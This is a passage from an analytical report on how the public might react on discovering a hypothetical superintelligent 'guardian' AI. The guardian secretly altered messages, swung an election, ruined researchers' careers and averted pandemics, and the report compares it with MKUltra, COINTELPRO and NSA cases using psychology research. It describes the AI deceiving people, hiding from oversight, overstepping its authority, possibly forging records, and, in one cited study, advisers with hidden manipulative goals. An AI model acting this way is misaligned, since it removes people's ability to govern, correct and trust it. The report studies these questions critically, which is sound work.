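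The election was paternalistic in an even stronger sense, because the guardian knew that many people had voted for the other candidate and overrode their choice.

A defender could reply that a superintelligence doesn't have to guess what people want. Lupoli describes the two kinds of lie as ends of a continuum, with a lie becoming less paternalistic as the liar learns more about the other person's wishes. An AI that had read everyone's mail for fifteen years might know people's preferences better than their friends do. If the guardian could show that it had judged those preferences correctly, this would weaken the belief that it had misjudged them. But a lie counts as plainly helpful only if the person deceived can also see the benefit, and the public would have to take the guardian's word for much of it. Accuracy is also a weaker answer to the complaint about autonomy. A patient may still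 object to being operated on without his consent, even if his doctor correctly predicted that he would agree.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) notes a similar objection to benign nudges, such as changing the default on an organ-donor form. On this view, even a helpful influence may do some harm if it bypasses people's deliberation.

The forty-one victims don't fit either category, because the guardian deceived them for other people's benefit. None of Levine and Schweitzer's senders helped one person by ruining another. The guardian's motive for harming the victims resembles the one the FBI claimed for COINTELPRO, which was to protect the public by disrupting particular people's lives. The two cases could still differ in whether the danger was real and whether the targets were chosen fairly. But the guardian's good intentions toward other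 people are not much of an answer to a researcher who lost her career.

### Whether people would see a machine without motives

People may also judge an AI more leniently because they don't think of machines as having motives. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination*, tested this in eight studies about sex discrimination in hiring. Participants read about a company whose selection process had disadvantaged women, with either a person or an algorithm making the decisions. People were less outraged when it was an algorithm, and less inclined to hold the company responsible or legally liable. The researchers call this the algorithmic outrage deficit, and attribute it to people seeing less prejudice behind an algorithm's decision than behind a person's.

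Although the deficit suggests that the public would be easier on a guardian than on the FBI, there is reason to doubt that it would carry over, because it depends on people thinking that the machine has no purposes. A reader can easily suppose that a hiring algorithm absorbed a bias from old data without wanting anything. The guardian chose which research to halt, picked an election to swing, and hid its tracks for fifteen years, which required anticipating what people would do if they knew. Few people who learned all this would think that the guardian had no purposes, and without that impression the studies give no reason to expect a milder reaction.

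The deficit also extended to praise, with companies gaining less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality than when employees did. This makes it hard to defend the guardian by saying both that it is only a machine and that it cared. People have less reason to blame a mere machine for the dead man, but they also have less reason to thank it for stopping the pandemics. If the guardian deserves thanks because it cared, then it is also the kind of agent that people can blame.

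A narrower version of the finding may still hold. People might accept that the guardian had no racial prejudice, no career to advance and no grudge against the people it ruined. Part of the anger over Tuskegee was anger at racism, and a guardian that people considered free of racism would avoid that part. But an AI without human vices could still be dangerous if it pursued some goal for which people were merely useful, and the guardian would have to overcome the suspicion that it was doing so.

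### Telling a good guardian from a hostile one

A guardian that cared about people would say so when discovered, but so would a hostile AI, because it would gain from being believed. If both are certain to say this, hearing it should not change anyone's estimate of which one they are dealing with.

Officials in the state programs also had reasons to lie, but their claims were easier to check. The Church Committee could compare testimony with files, including memos that officials had expected no outsider to read, and some colleagues remembered events differently. A superintelligence may have left only the records it wanted to leave, and it has no colleagues who could contradict it.

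In principle, investigators could look inside the system. Carroll and colleagues describe an AI as intending an effect when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behavior serves some objective. They take one proposed test from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. It requires that the system performed the action, that it could have done something else, and that no alternative was better by its own values and its own picture of the world. The first two conditions are easy to check for a halted pandemic. The third requires knowing what the system values, which Carroll and colleagues note is hard to determine in existing models. A guardian that loves humanity would meet all three conditions by stopping a pandemic, and so would one that needs a functioning civilization for another fifty years.

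We also can't safely assume that an AI's stated preferences reveal what drives it. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues note that worries about misaligned AI presuppose that models have consistent preferences that influence their behavior, which researchers had not yet rigorously tested. They examined the link between preferences and behavior in five leading language models. A guardian far more advanced than these models might have stable preferences, but people would need a way to discover them that didn't rely on its own account.

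The guardian's restraint is better evidence of good intentions than anything it says. An AI strong enough to stop a nuclear launch could presumably have done great damage in fifteen years, and it didn't. Suppose a well-meaning guardian would always have left people alive and mostly free over that period, while a hostile one would have done so one time in five. The restraint would then multiply the odds of good intentions by five. But nobody knows how to estimate the one-in-five figure, because a patient AI with bad aims might show the same restraint for fifteen years or for fifty. People would also have to trust the evidence of what the guardian had and hadn't done.

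*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that people can tell when someone has been good to them. In the study, 233 participants asked an AI adviser for help with hypothetical decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to deal with criticism at work. Each decision had one good option and three bad ones. Some participants got a neutral adviser. Others got one with a hidden scoring rule, which gave it 100 points for steering the user to a particular bad option, 50 for any other bad option and nothing for the good one. A third group got an adviser with the same rule and a list of manipulation tactics. All three advisers ran on GPT-4o, and each conversation lasted at least ten turns.

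In the emotional scenarios, participants switched to a bad option in about 42% of cases with either manipulative adviser and in 13% with the neutral one. PNAS published the study in September 2026, and according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the published version reports roughly five to eight times higher odds of preferring the worse option with the misaligned advisers. The tactics did not reliably increase the effect of the hidden goal.

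Most participants still called these advisers helpful. For purchases, 97.5% of those with the neutral adviser did so, compared with 86.8% of those whose adviser had only the hidden goal. Someone who first thought the two advisers equally likely, then found theirs helpful, should have raised the probability that it was the neutral one only from 50% to 53%. In the emotional scenarios the figures were 87.2% and 86.5%, so that probability should barely have changed.

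Without being asked, 13% of participants who got purchase advice from the adviser with only a hidden goal mentioned possible ulterior motives, as did 29% of those whose adviser also had the tactics. Nobody with the neutral adviser did. Suspicion was therefore a good sign that something was wrong, but most people whose adviser had a hidden goal voiced none. The choices were hypothetical, and a direct question might have brought out more doubts. On the other hand, GPT-4o is far weaker than any guardian would be, and it had only three conversations to win each person over.

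Advice that pleases people is weak evidence of good intent, even when nobody has planted a hidden goal. Cheng (2026) found that AI models endorse users' actions 49% more often than other people do. A guardian that had been altering messages for years might also have shaped the opinions by which people judged it. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes a similar effect in 2,500 participants, who drifted toward a biased writing assistant's view without noticing.

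This evidence could support opposite forecasts, because people may believe in good motives without good reason. Most of Sabour's participants were trusting, but they gave their ratings before they learned of the hidden goal. Lupoli's participants already knew about the lie when they gave theirs, and they doubted the liar even when he had nothing to gain. People who had just discovered the guardian would be in the same position as Lupoli's participants. They might remember the past fifteen years as good, but they would now have a reason to wonder why those years had been good.

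### Good intentions in the worked case

Good intentions would reduce anger over the pandemics and the launch more than anger over the election, and only among people who believed the guardian meant well. Suppose anger would be 8 among people who don't believe this and 5 among those who do, with most of the remaining anger due to the election and the death. If 40% of the public believes it, average anger is 6.8, but almost nobody would be near that average because people would be at either 5 or 8. The state programs also divided people, but a dispute about what the guardian wanted would be harder to settle, because no committee could subpoena its files and be confident of having all of them.

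Trust would probably split as it did between Levine and Schweitzer's two games. Many people might rely on the guardian to stop the next pandemic, because it had evidently wanted to stop the last two. They would have much less reason to believe its account of the election, or its assurance that there was nothing else to find. The forecast based on historical cases should therefore predict a smaller loss of trust in the guardian's goodwill, but not in its honesty.

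Demands for punishment should weaken as belief in the good motive spreads, but demands for compensation depend less on motive. The forty people who lost their careers and the family of the one who died would have the same losses whatever the guardian had intended. If it claimed to care about people, they could reasonably ask why it had done nothing for them in fifteen years.

A guardian that meant well might face either weaker or stronger attempts to remove it. People convinced of its goodwill would have less reason to want it gone. Those who weren't convinced would have more reason than anyone had after Tuskegee or COINTELPRO, because a superintelligence that only pretended to care would be much more dangerous than a dishonest agency. A small group with that fear might try harder to shut the guardian down than a large group that was only angry.

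Changes in behavior would depend least on the guardian's motive. Once people know that something has been altering messages, they have a practical reason to confirm important ones in person, and an officer who receives a launch order has a reason to doubt it. Even if he learned that the guardian altered the last order out of kindness, he would not know whether the next one was real.

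## What changes if the guardian was competent

Unlike Ultra, most of the exposed state programs achieved little to justify the harm they did. A guardian that had stopped two pandemics and a nuclear launch would have a far better record, so its defenders would expect the public to judge it less harshly. Its success would answer some of the complaints people made about the state programs, but it would also rule out excuses that officials relied on.

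### What MKUltra achieved

The people behind MKUltra wanted ways to control behavior, such as a truth serum, a knockout pill, or a drug that would make someone agree to spy. In a 1960 study, Sidney Gottlieb, the chemist who guided the program, wrote that he knew of no effective drug of any of these kinds. Inspector General John Earman drew on that study in the CIA's *Report of Inspection of MKULTRA* (1963) and wrote that little had changed since. Over eight years, officers had used disabling drugs in only nine operations, mostly interrogations. Earman did see real progress in interrogation, but it came from a psychological theory in which drugs played only a supporting part. Although he was critical of the program, he still credited it with "major accomplishments" in his cover memo.

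The CIA could hardly have learned much from the tests on unsuspecting Americans. Federal narcotics agents gave people drugs in ordinary settings and watched what happened, but they had no scientific training and usually lost sight of their subjects after a few hours. Senator Edward Kennedy said at a 1977 hearing that the CIA itself admitted these tests made little scientific sense (U.S. Senate, *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification*, 1977). He also spoke of at least one death, that of Frank Olson, a civilian working for the Army who fell from a New York hotel window in 1953, about a week after CIA officers secretly gave him LSD.

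The danger that prompted the program also turned out to be smaller than officials had feared. They had worried that communist interrogators were using drugs to brainwash prisoners, but John Gittinger, a former CIA psychologist, told the senators he had concluded by the early 1960s that the interrogators got their results through isolation and prolonged stress.

These failures removed the defense of necessity, the claim that someone did harm because it was the only way to prevent something worse. That defense needs a real danger and a method that works, and MKUltra's officials could show neither convincingly. The CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, told the senators he found it abhorrent to use a human being as a guinea pig, however great the cause. The U.S. Senate's *Human Drug Testing by the CIA, 1977* (1977) records a second hearing, where the opening speaker said that in the United States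 the ends never justify the means. Either principle would condemn the guardian too. But these principles were easy to apply to MKUltra, because nobody had to weigh Olson's death against lives the experiments had saved. People might be less strict if they believed the guardian's methods had stopped two pandemics.

Failure also helped the officials, because they could say they had been mistaken. Gittinger called it "utter stupidity" to have sent CIA money to researchers abroad. Kennedy thanked him for his fairness, and Senator Daniel Inouye told him and another witness that the committee had not called them as people who had committed crimes. Their candor about mistakes was only one possible reason for the gentle treatment, since both men had come voluntarily to discuss events at least twelve years old. A guardian famous for its competence would have more trouble claiming that it had been mistaken.

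### Mistakes and betrayals

Psychologists distinguish failures of competence, in which someone lacks the necessary skill or knowledge, from failures of integrity, in which someone breaks a principle that others expected them to keep. In *Removing the shadow of suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) studied how people repair trust after each. Participants watched a job interview with an accountant who was accused of filing an incorrect tax return in a previous job. Some heard that the candidate hadn't known the tax rules well enough, and others that the candidate had done it deliberately to please a client. The candidate then either apologized or denied responsibility.

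Trust recovered better after an apology than after a denial when the accusation concerned competence, but the reverse was true when it concerned integrity. Apologies also worked better if evidence of guilt later emerged, and denials worked better if later evidence pointed to innocence.

An apology admits guilt and promises improvement. People readily believe that an accountant who got the tax rules wrong can learn them, so the promise helps restore trust. A deliberate fraud seems to show what kind of person the accountant is, so admitting it loses more trust than the promise restores. In two more laboratory studies with participants from two countries, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (*Silence Speaks Volumes*, 2007) found that refusing to comment is a poor response in either case, because it neither disputes the guilt nor promises improvement.

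The 1977 hearing had a rough parallel. Philip Goldman, the other former CIA employee who testified with Gittinger, said he had only handled money and receipts for the testing in San Francisco. Kennedy then showed him a 1963 document in which Goldman had reviewed the experiments themselves, and plainly did not believe his account. Two witnesses are too few to generalize from, but a denial is clearly harder to sustain when the questioner has the files.

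The guardian would have little chance of presenting its main acts as failures of competence, because swinging an election is deliberate and hiding for fifteen years takes constant skill. People would therefore treat both as failures of integrity. A denial works best for such failures, but the guardian could not credibly deny what the public had already discovered. An apology is suited to cases with evidence of guilt but poorly suited to deliberate acts. The experiments don't show which consideration would matter more, and neither response looks promising.

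The comparison is imperfect because Fuoli describes integrity violations as deliberate abuses of another person's trust for personal gain. A well-meaning guardian gained little for itself, and nobody had placed any trust in it because nobody knew it existed. People would first lose trust in the messages it altered and the election it swung, and an apology from the guardian would not restore that trust.

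The one death in the worked case is different because it could have been a mistake. If the guardian didn't foresee that its actions would kill the man, it could apologize for an error, as Gittinger did. If it did foresee his death, it traded his life for other people's. His family might find an error easier to forgive, but everyone else would have to ask how reliable the guardian's forecasts had been when it decided whose careers to ruin.

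### Disasters within its reach

So far, this report has considered the guardian's responsibility only for what it did. A competent guardian would also be responsible for much that it did not do, and the psychology of blame helps explain why.

*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) describes how people get from noticing that something bad has happened to blaming someone for it. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) set out the process as a series of steps. People first decide whether someone caused the event and whether they did it on purpose. If it was intentional, people consider the person's reasons and blame them less if those reasons justify the act. If it was unintentional, people ask whether the person should have prevented the event and whether the person could have.

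Most people and governments escape blame for most disasters because they could not have prevented them. Few would blame a village doctor for failing to cure a disease that has no cure. This defense would be much weaker for the guardian. Suppose twenty great disasters threatened during its fifteen years, and it stopped three of them, the two pandemics and the launch.

disasters to explain = disasters it could have stopped − disasters it stopped

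If the guardian had stopped three disasters, it would have three others to explain if it could have stopped six, and fifteen if it could have stopped eighteen, even though it saved the same people in both cases. Each success would also be evidence of its ability. After it had stopped two engineered pandemics, anyone who had lost a parent to a natural one would want to know why it had not stopped that one too.

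The guardian could rarely use ignorance as an excuse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains that whether someone is responsible for an event depends partly on what they knew or understood. The guardian had been reading and altering messages around the world, so it would often have seen a disaster coming. If it did and chose not to act, people may come to see the disaster as something it allowed rather than something it failed to prevent. In the steps that Malle and colleagues describe, the discussion then moves from what the guardian could do to what its reasons were, and it would have to justify its inaction in each disaster it could have prevented.

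Nobody had appointed the guardian, but it had secretly taken the job anyway and had sometimes kept other people from doing theirs. That weakens the reply it could give, that it had no more obligation than a stranger on a beach has to act as a lifeguard. If one of the laboratories it shut down would also have developed a vaccine, the guardian helped cause the deaths that the vaccine would have prevented.

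People usually judge those who allow harm less harshly than those who do it, so fifteen unprevented disasters would cause less anger than fifteen attacks. The blame could still be considerable, as it was for Churchill over Coventry. Spellman's *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to the 2014 theory, argues that blame depends on imagining how events could have gone differently. When a superintelligence could have intervened, people can imagine a better outcome for almost any event.

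### Replies borrowed from theology

Religious thinkers have long debated a version of this question, the problem of evil. In David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, the character Philo repeats a puzzle he credits to Epicurus. If God wants to prevent evil but can't, he is not all-powerful, and if he can but doesn't want to, he is not good. The guardian is not all-powerful, so it can exist alongside disasters without contradiction. It still has the practical problem of persuading bereaved people that it had good enough reasons for not preventing those disasters.

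The guardian's simplest reply is that it couldn't have helped. Many people would accept this after an earthquake, which altering messages can't stop. But if the guardian could predict earthquakes, it might have emptied the city with a false gas alarm the evening before. People would have no easy way to find out whether it could, because it is much harder for an agent to prove that it lacks an ability than to prove that it has one by using it. A guardian that did establish its limits would have much less to explain, and it could apologize for what it was unable to do rather than for what it chose not to do.

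A second possible reply is that the guardian was respecting human choice. Theologians have argued that a world of free people is worth the evil that some of them do, and Tegmark's protector god lets people feel in charge of their lives. This reply might justify allowing a smoker's cancer, or a financial crisis that followed from policies people had voted for. It doesn't justify allowing a childhood disease, which nobody chose, and it justifies allowing a massacre only if the killers' freedom matters more than their victims' lives. The guardian in the worked case had also overridden an entire electorate, so it could claim only that it interfered when enough was at stake. People would then ask why their own disaster had not been serious enough.

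The guardian could also give the protector god's reason for holding back, that a rescue might have exposed it and so ended its protection of everyone else. To quantify that risk, let *p* be the chance that a particular rescue leads to discovery and *L* the number of lives that would be lost if the protection ended.

expected cost of a rescue = *p* × *L*

The better the guardian is at hiding, the fewer disasters this reply excuses. Suppose that *L* is one million. If a rescue has a 1% chance of exposing the guardian, the expected loss from exposure is 10,000 lives. By this reasoning, the guardian should let a dam collapse if that would kill 3,000 people, but prevent a collapse that would kill 50,000. If the chance of exposure is only 0.01%, the expected loss falls to 100 lives, and the guardian should save the 3,000 too.

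A defender could argue that *p* would rise with every rescue, because a long run of lucky escapes would make people suspicious. That is fair, and it means the guardian could not have stopped everything. But discovery also tests the other number, the loss expected from exposure. If the guardian keeps preventing disasters after everyone knows about it, exposure has not ended the protection, and the guardian let the people below the dam die to avoid a loss that never came. It might have expected a worse reaction, which would be an honest mistake about people and one of the few excuses available to it.

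Some theists hold that God has reasons humans can't understand, and a superintelligence could claim the same about its own reasons with some plausibility. But a hostile AI could make the same claim, and people would expect a superintelligence to be able to explain at least the easy cases.

### Whether people take secrecy as a sign of quality

People may also give a secret actor too much credit, which would help the guardian. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on how Americans judge secret information about foreign policy. In the first, participants making recommendations about foreign political candidates gave more weight to information labeled secret than to public information. In the second, participants rated government documents as better when the documents were supposedly secret. The third repeated this result with a National Security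 Council document, and participants also thought better of other people's decisions when they were based on secret information.

The documents did not differ in substance. *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, the psychologists' New York Times essay on this research, describes an experiment that used two real policy papers from 1995 about stopping a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. The papers had been released by the time of the experiment, so only the label made them seem secret. Writing after Snowden's revelations, the psychologists warned that people might overvalue the NSA's information for the same reason.

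If this tendency applied to the guardian, people would assume that an agent with so much hidden knowledge had made wise decisions, including the decision to let the dam collapse. But the participants in these experiments saw documents that still seemed secret, and they had no reason to feel deceived. Exposure lets people judge the quality of secret work directly, so they have less need to guess at it from the "secret" label. Before 1975, someone who had heard rumors of a CIA mind-control program might have imagined brilliant scientists with terrifying drugs. The surviving files showed narcotics agents, red bedroom curtains and poor record-keeping.

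The tendency might survive better for the guardian than for the CIA. Even after people discovered the guardian, much of what it knew would stay hidden or be too complicated for them to assess, so they would still have to guess. Research on partial secrecy suggests they might guess in the guardian's favor. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) presents two survey experiments on military action and argues that selective leaks from unnamed officials raise support because people infer that the policy is succeeding.

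People can also think a secret actor is capable and still disapprove of its secrecy. In the survey experiment reported in *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, respondents generally disliked secret negotiations. They were more tolerant when secrecy made an agreement more likely, and less tolerant when a government used it to avoid criticism at home. A competent guardian could justify acting secretly to stop the nuclear launch, because it could not have stopped it openly. Its silence about the election looks more like avoiding criticism.

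### Credit, blame and fear

Competence should move the forecast in several directions. People should give the guardian more credit for what it prevented, because they would have less reason to attribute the outcome to luck. They would also be more confident that it could stop the next pandemic than anyone was that the CIA could produce a truth serum. The warm reception of Ultra supports this part of the forecast.

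The historical record probably understates the blame a competent guardian would face. In the worked case, forty-one people suffered directly from what the guardian did, but a highly capable guardian would also face everyone who had lost somebody to a disaster it could have stopped. That could be millions of people, and they would be harder to compensate than the victims of MKUltra, because each claim would depend on what the guardian could have done and at what risk. Many of them would want an explanation more than money. Their anger would also be harder to predict than that of the forty-one, since some would accept the guardian's reasons and others would find them insulting.

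The state programs are the weakest guide to how much people would fear the guardian. Earman warned in 1963 that disclosure could provoke a serious reaction from the American public, but what the public eventually learned was partly reassuring, because the drugs did not work. The transcript of the 1977 hearing records laughter about the San Francisco safe house. If Gottlieb had found a pill that made people obey, few people would have laughed, and shutting down the program would not have calmed the public, because somebody would still have known how to make the pill. The guardian can already alter a launch order and change the result of an election, and it would still be able to do so after a sincere apology.

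## Whether a protective record would outweigh the concealment

The guardian's best answer to people who fear its power is that it has used that power to protect them. In the worked case, it stopped two engineered pandemics and a nuclear launch, which together might have killed hundreds of millions of people. The harm it did, forty-one victims and one swung election, could look small by comparison. But this answer would persuade only people who believe that the guardian prevented these disasters and think that doing so makes up for the harm. If 60% of the public believed the record and two-thirds of those believers thought it was enough, only 40% of the public would be persuaded.

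### Credit for disasters that did not happen

People remember who came to help after a flood ruined their houses. When somebody prevents a flood, people have an ordinary week, and to feel grateful they have to imagine the damage that would otherwise have happened.

Voters don't seem to act on this comparison. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending in American counties with the results of presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief after a disaster won votes. They estimate that raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.77 percentage points. Spending on disaster preparation, such as flood protection and earthquake planning, had no detectable effect on votes, even though they estimate that each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within a single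 election cycle and about $15 in the long run.

Healy and Malhotra considered several explanations, including that voters can't observe how bad a disaster would have been without the preparation, but they had no direct test of that one. They found that relief won votes only when it was paid to individuals, not when it went to shared purposes such as clearing debris. Voters may therefore have been rewarding checks rather than visible help. Neither explanation favors the guardian, because protection from a pandemic is invisible and nobody receives a check for it.

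Other researchers doubt that voters are so indifferent. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor found more public interest in preparedness than earlier work had suggested. Both findings could be right, because people may want good levees and still not notice who built them. A voter who can't tell whether the money was well spent also has a reason not to reward whoever spent it.

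Visible prevention may fare better. Healy and Malhotra point to airport security, on which the US government spent heavily after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and which every passenger could see. They also describe Project Impact, a late-1990s program that gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and residents in preparing for disasters. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in counties with the program than elsewhere. They call this only suggestive, since the counties may have differed in other ways.

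Discovery would make the guardian's record more visible than any levee, because everybody would be talking about it. That attention might not last. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The second figure counts only first choices, which explains part of the drop, but the drop is still steep for a city that had been under water three years earlier. People who had been spared a disaster entirely might lose interest sooner.

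The guardian's skill also makes its record less convincing, because the earlier it stops a disaster, the fewer people suffer and the less evidence there is that the disaster was coming. If it had let an engineered virus infect two hundred people before containing it, there would be graves, hospital charts and a sequenced genome. Because it halted the research instead, there may be only some files and a laboratory that closed early.

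### Fifty-four plots

Defenders of NSA surveillance made a more specific claim to have prevented disasters than defenders of the other state programs did. After Snowden's documents appeared, General Keith Alexander, the agency's director, said that its surveillance had led to the disruption of 42 terrorist plots and the identification of 12 people who had given terrorists material support. Of these 54 cases, 13 had a link to the United States, according to the Daily Herald's *Surveillance prevented 54 terror cases, NSA says*.

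The 54 cases covered two programs, one that collected Americans' phone records in bulk and one that gathered internet data. At a Senate hearing covered by the Associated Press (2013), the NSA's deputy director, John Inglis, said the phone records had contributed 12 times. Senator Patrick Leahy, who chaired the hearing, said the list the agency had given Congress did not show dozens of plots, let alone 54. On October 2, Alexander conceded that the phone database had foiled only one plot, or perhaps two (The Washington Times, 2013).

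The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency in the executive branch, published its own review of the phone records program on January 23, 2014, according to its chairman's testimony to Congress, *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014). Even with classified briefings, the board could not find one investigation of a threat to the country in which the records had made a real difference to the outcome. It concluded that the program had shown "minimal value" against terrorism. A presidential review group had decided the month before that investigators could have obtained the useful records in time with conventional orders.

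| What officials or reviewers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Cases in which either program helped, worldwide | 54 |
| Of those, cases with a link to the United States | 13 |
| Cases to which the phone records contributed | 12 |
| Plots that the phone records foiled | 1 or 2 |
| Threats to the United States where the phone records changed the outcome | 0 |

The number could fall this far without anyone inventing a plot, because each row measures something different. The guardian's claims are ambiguous in the same way. "It stopped a pandemic" could mean that the guardian slowed down some dangerous research, or that millions of people would have died without it. To support the stronger meaning, investigators would have to show that the researchers were making a dangerous virus, that it would have escaped or somebody meant to release it, and that no inspector or police force would have intervened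 in time. No file could settle the last point, because it depends on what other people would have done and not, like the first, on what was in a laboratory.

An inflated claim also does more harm to whoever makes it than a modest one does good. If Alexander had claimed only two foiled plots at the start, most people would have had no opinion on the phone records' usefulness. Instead, by October the story was that officials had exaggerated as well as kept secrets. A guardian that claimed to have averted twenty disasters but could support only three would be worse off than one that claimed three and could support them all.

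### Evidence that a forger could also produce

Unlike the NSA, the guardian could have altered every electronic record that bears on its claims, so a convincing file proves little.

Probability theory makes this exact. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the guardian's record is genuine and that the guardian made it up. The guardian then publishes its evidence, such as laboratory emails, a viral genome and a copy of the launch order. A guardian with a genuine record would almost certainly be able to produce all this, say with probability 0.99. One that could forge documents would be nearly as sure to produce it, say with probability 0.95. By Bayes' theorem,

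probability that the record is genuine = 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.95) = 0.51

The evidence moves this person from 50% to 51%, however detailed or shocking the files are, because the change depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is 1.04 to 1 here. Ten files of the same kind would raise the figure only to 60% even if they were independent, and they would not be, since someone who can forge one can forge the rest.

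Suppose investigators find a check that a genuine record would always pass and a forged one would pass only one time in twenty. The ratio is then 20 to 1, and a pass raises the same person's confidence from 50% to 95%, far more than a large collection of files would.

Such a check has to rest on evidence outside the guardian's reach. A hospital might have frozen a sample of the engineered virus years before anyone knew about the guardian. A researcher might have kept a paper notebook. The people who planned to release the virus might confess and describe details that appear in none of the published files. None of this evidence is entirely safe, because a superintelligence could pay somebody to plant a notebook or a vial. If a dishonest guardian had a one-in-four chance of being able to rig the check, a pass would raise the person's confidence only from 50% to 78%. If it could certainly rig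 the check, a pass would leave that confidence at 50%.

The result also depends on how likely a person thought the record was to be genuine before the check. Somebody who started at 10% would reach 69% after the record passed an unrigged check, and somebody who started at 1% would reach 17%. The same successful check could therefore leave three people, all reasoning correctly, with different views, one nearly certain the record was genuine, another leaning toward belief and a third still thinking it was probably fabricated.

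Protection that people can observe as it happens might be better evidence than anything from the past fifteen years. If the guardian warned investigators about another laboratory and they found the virus there themselves, they would no longer depend on its archives. But a hostile AI could arrange for the virus to be there, so the strength of this evidence would depend on how well investigators could trace who made the virus and why.

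### Taking its word for the rest

Even a thorough investigation would cover only part of what the guardian did, so people would have to decide how far to believe its account of the rest. Its good behavior after being discovered might make that easier, but Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) found in *Promises and lies* that good conduct only partly repairs trust after a lie.

The study's 262 participants, nearly all between 19 and 22 years old, played seven rounds of a game with what they believed was the same partner. In each round, they could take $6 or pass it on. If they passed it on, it became $18, and the partner decided how much to send back. The researchers had fixed the partner's choices in advance, so that the partner returned nothing in the first two rounds and half, or $9, in every later one. Participants learned of these choices even in rounds when they had taken the money.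 Half of the participants also received false promises before the first two rounds, such as "I'll really return $12 this time." Everyone saw the same choices, so a lasting difference between the groups would come from the lies.

Participants who had heard no lies mostly forgave the partner. By the sixth round, those who had heard lies were 36 percentage points less likely to pass the money. The researchers extended the trend with a statistical model and estimate a permanent gap of 37 points. The standard error is 17 points, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction is fairly clear. Based on the earnings they report, about 89% of people would eventually pass the money after bad treatment alone, and about 52% after bad treatment with lies.

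Some participants also got a message before the third round. A promise to split the money from then on raised passing in that round by 58 points among people their partner had not lied to. The increase was 51 points smaller among people who had been lied to. An apology alone made no clear difference to either group, though Schweitzer and colleagues note that their apology offered no explanation or compensation.

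This suggests that a new promise from the guardian would do little to restore trust. Years of visible good conduct would do more, but would not bring trust back to where it might have been without the concealment. The experiment may even be too optimistic, because participants could not avoid seeing their partner's later good behavior, while a person who refuses to read anything the guardian publishes will not learn that it has been truthful.

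In another respect the experiment is too harsh, because the partner lied to take the participant's money, while most of the guardian's lies were meant to keep people safe. Levine and Schweitzer's coin game showed that people treat a helpful liar very differently from a selfish one. The experiment's findings apply best to people whom the guardian's deception harmed. The forty who lost their careers are in roughly the position of a participant who trusted a promise, passed $6 and got nothing back.

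### How much success outweighs secrecy

Suppose the checks succeed and people accept that the guardian saved millions of lives. The best evidence on whether that would outweigh the concealment comes from the experiments in which Myrick varied secrecy and success separately.

In November 2018 she gave three samples of about 1,000 American adults short accounts of a crisis abroad, either a dictator who tortured his people or a civil war that threatened to spread. The US government intervened, and either informed the American public or kept the operation completely secret. Respondents rated their approval from 1 to 7, then learned whether the operation had worked and rated it again. In every version the deaths included many foreign civilians but no Americans.

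In the second experiment, some respondents also read that more than 80% of the public opposed interfering. In the third, those who read about a secret operation also read that military experts had agreed secrecy would not affect the outcome. The table gives the change in approval, in points on the seven-point scale.

| | Secrecy, outcome unknown | Secrecy, outcome known | Success rather than failure |
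|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | −0.59 | −0.18 | +1.20 |
| Second, with public opposition in some versions | −0.58 | −0.27 | +1.21 |
| Third, with secrecy that served no purpose | −0.89 | −0.50 | +1.19 |

Success mattered about 2.5 to 6.5 times as much as secrecy. People also minded secrecy much less once they knew the outcome, perhaps because they had earlier taken secrecy as a sign that something would go wrong. Asking for two ratings might have drawn extra attention to the outcome, so Myrick repeated the first experiment with a fourth sample that gave only one rating, at the end, and the effect of secrecy was even smaller.

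These results are the strongest support for the guardian's defenders. If Americans will accept a secret war that works, they might accept a secret guardian that works. But her estimates show only limited acceptance. Average approval of a successful secret operation was about 4.2 in the first two experiments and 4.0 in the third, on a scale whose midpoint is 4. Success moved people from mild disapproval to near indifference. It didn't cancel the objection to secrecy, since successful open operations scored higher than successful secret ones in all three experiments. People could likewise give the guardian full credit for its protective record and still hold the concealment against it.

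In the third experiment, pointless secrecy reduced approval about two to three times as much as ordinary secrecy once people knew the outcome. In the worked case, that larger penalty would apply to the fifteen years of general concealment but not to the altered launch order, which had to be secret to work. In *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, Myrick found that people also tolerate secrecy better when it protects sensitive information. That tolerance would extend to withholding the recipe for an engineered virus, but not to hiding the guardian's existence.

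People can also credit an agency with protecting them without believing that it respects them. Busby and Slick's *Glasnost for US Intelligence* reports polling in which Americans generally regarded the intelligence agencies as effective, especially at preventing terrorism, but were less convinced that the agencies respected privacy and civil liberties. The polling followed more than a decade of public argument over controversial programs. People seem able to hold both opinions for a long time without either weakening the other.

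### Why the experiments may flatter the guardian

Myrick's respondents judged what their government had done to other people. The civilians who died lived in unnamed countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America or the Middle East. People judging the guardian would instead be deciding whether to approve of what it had done to them.

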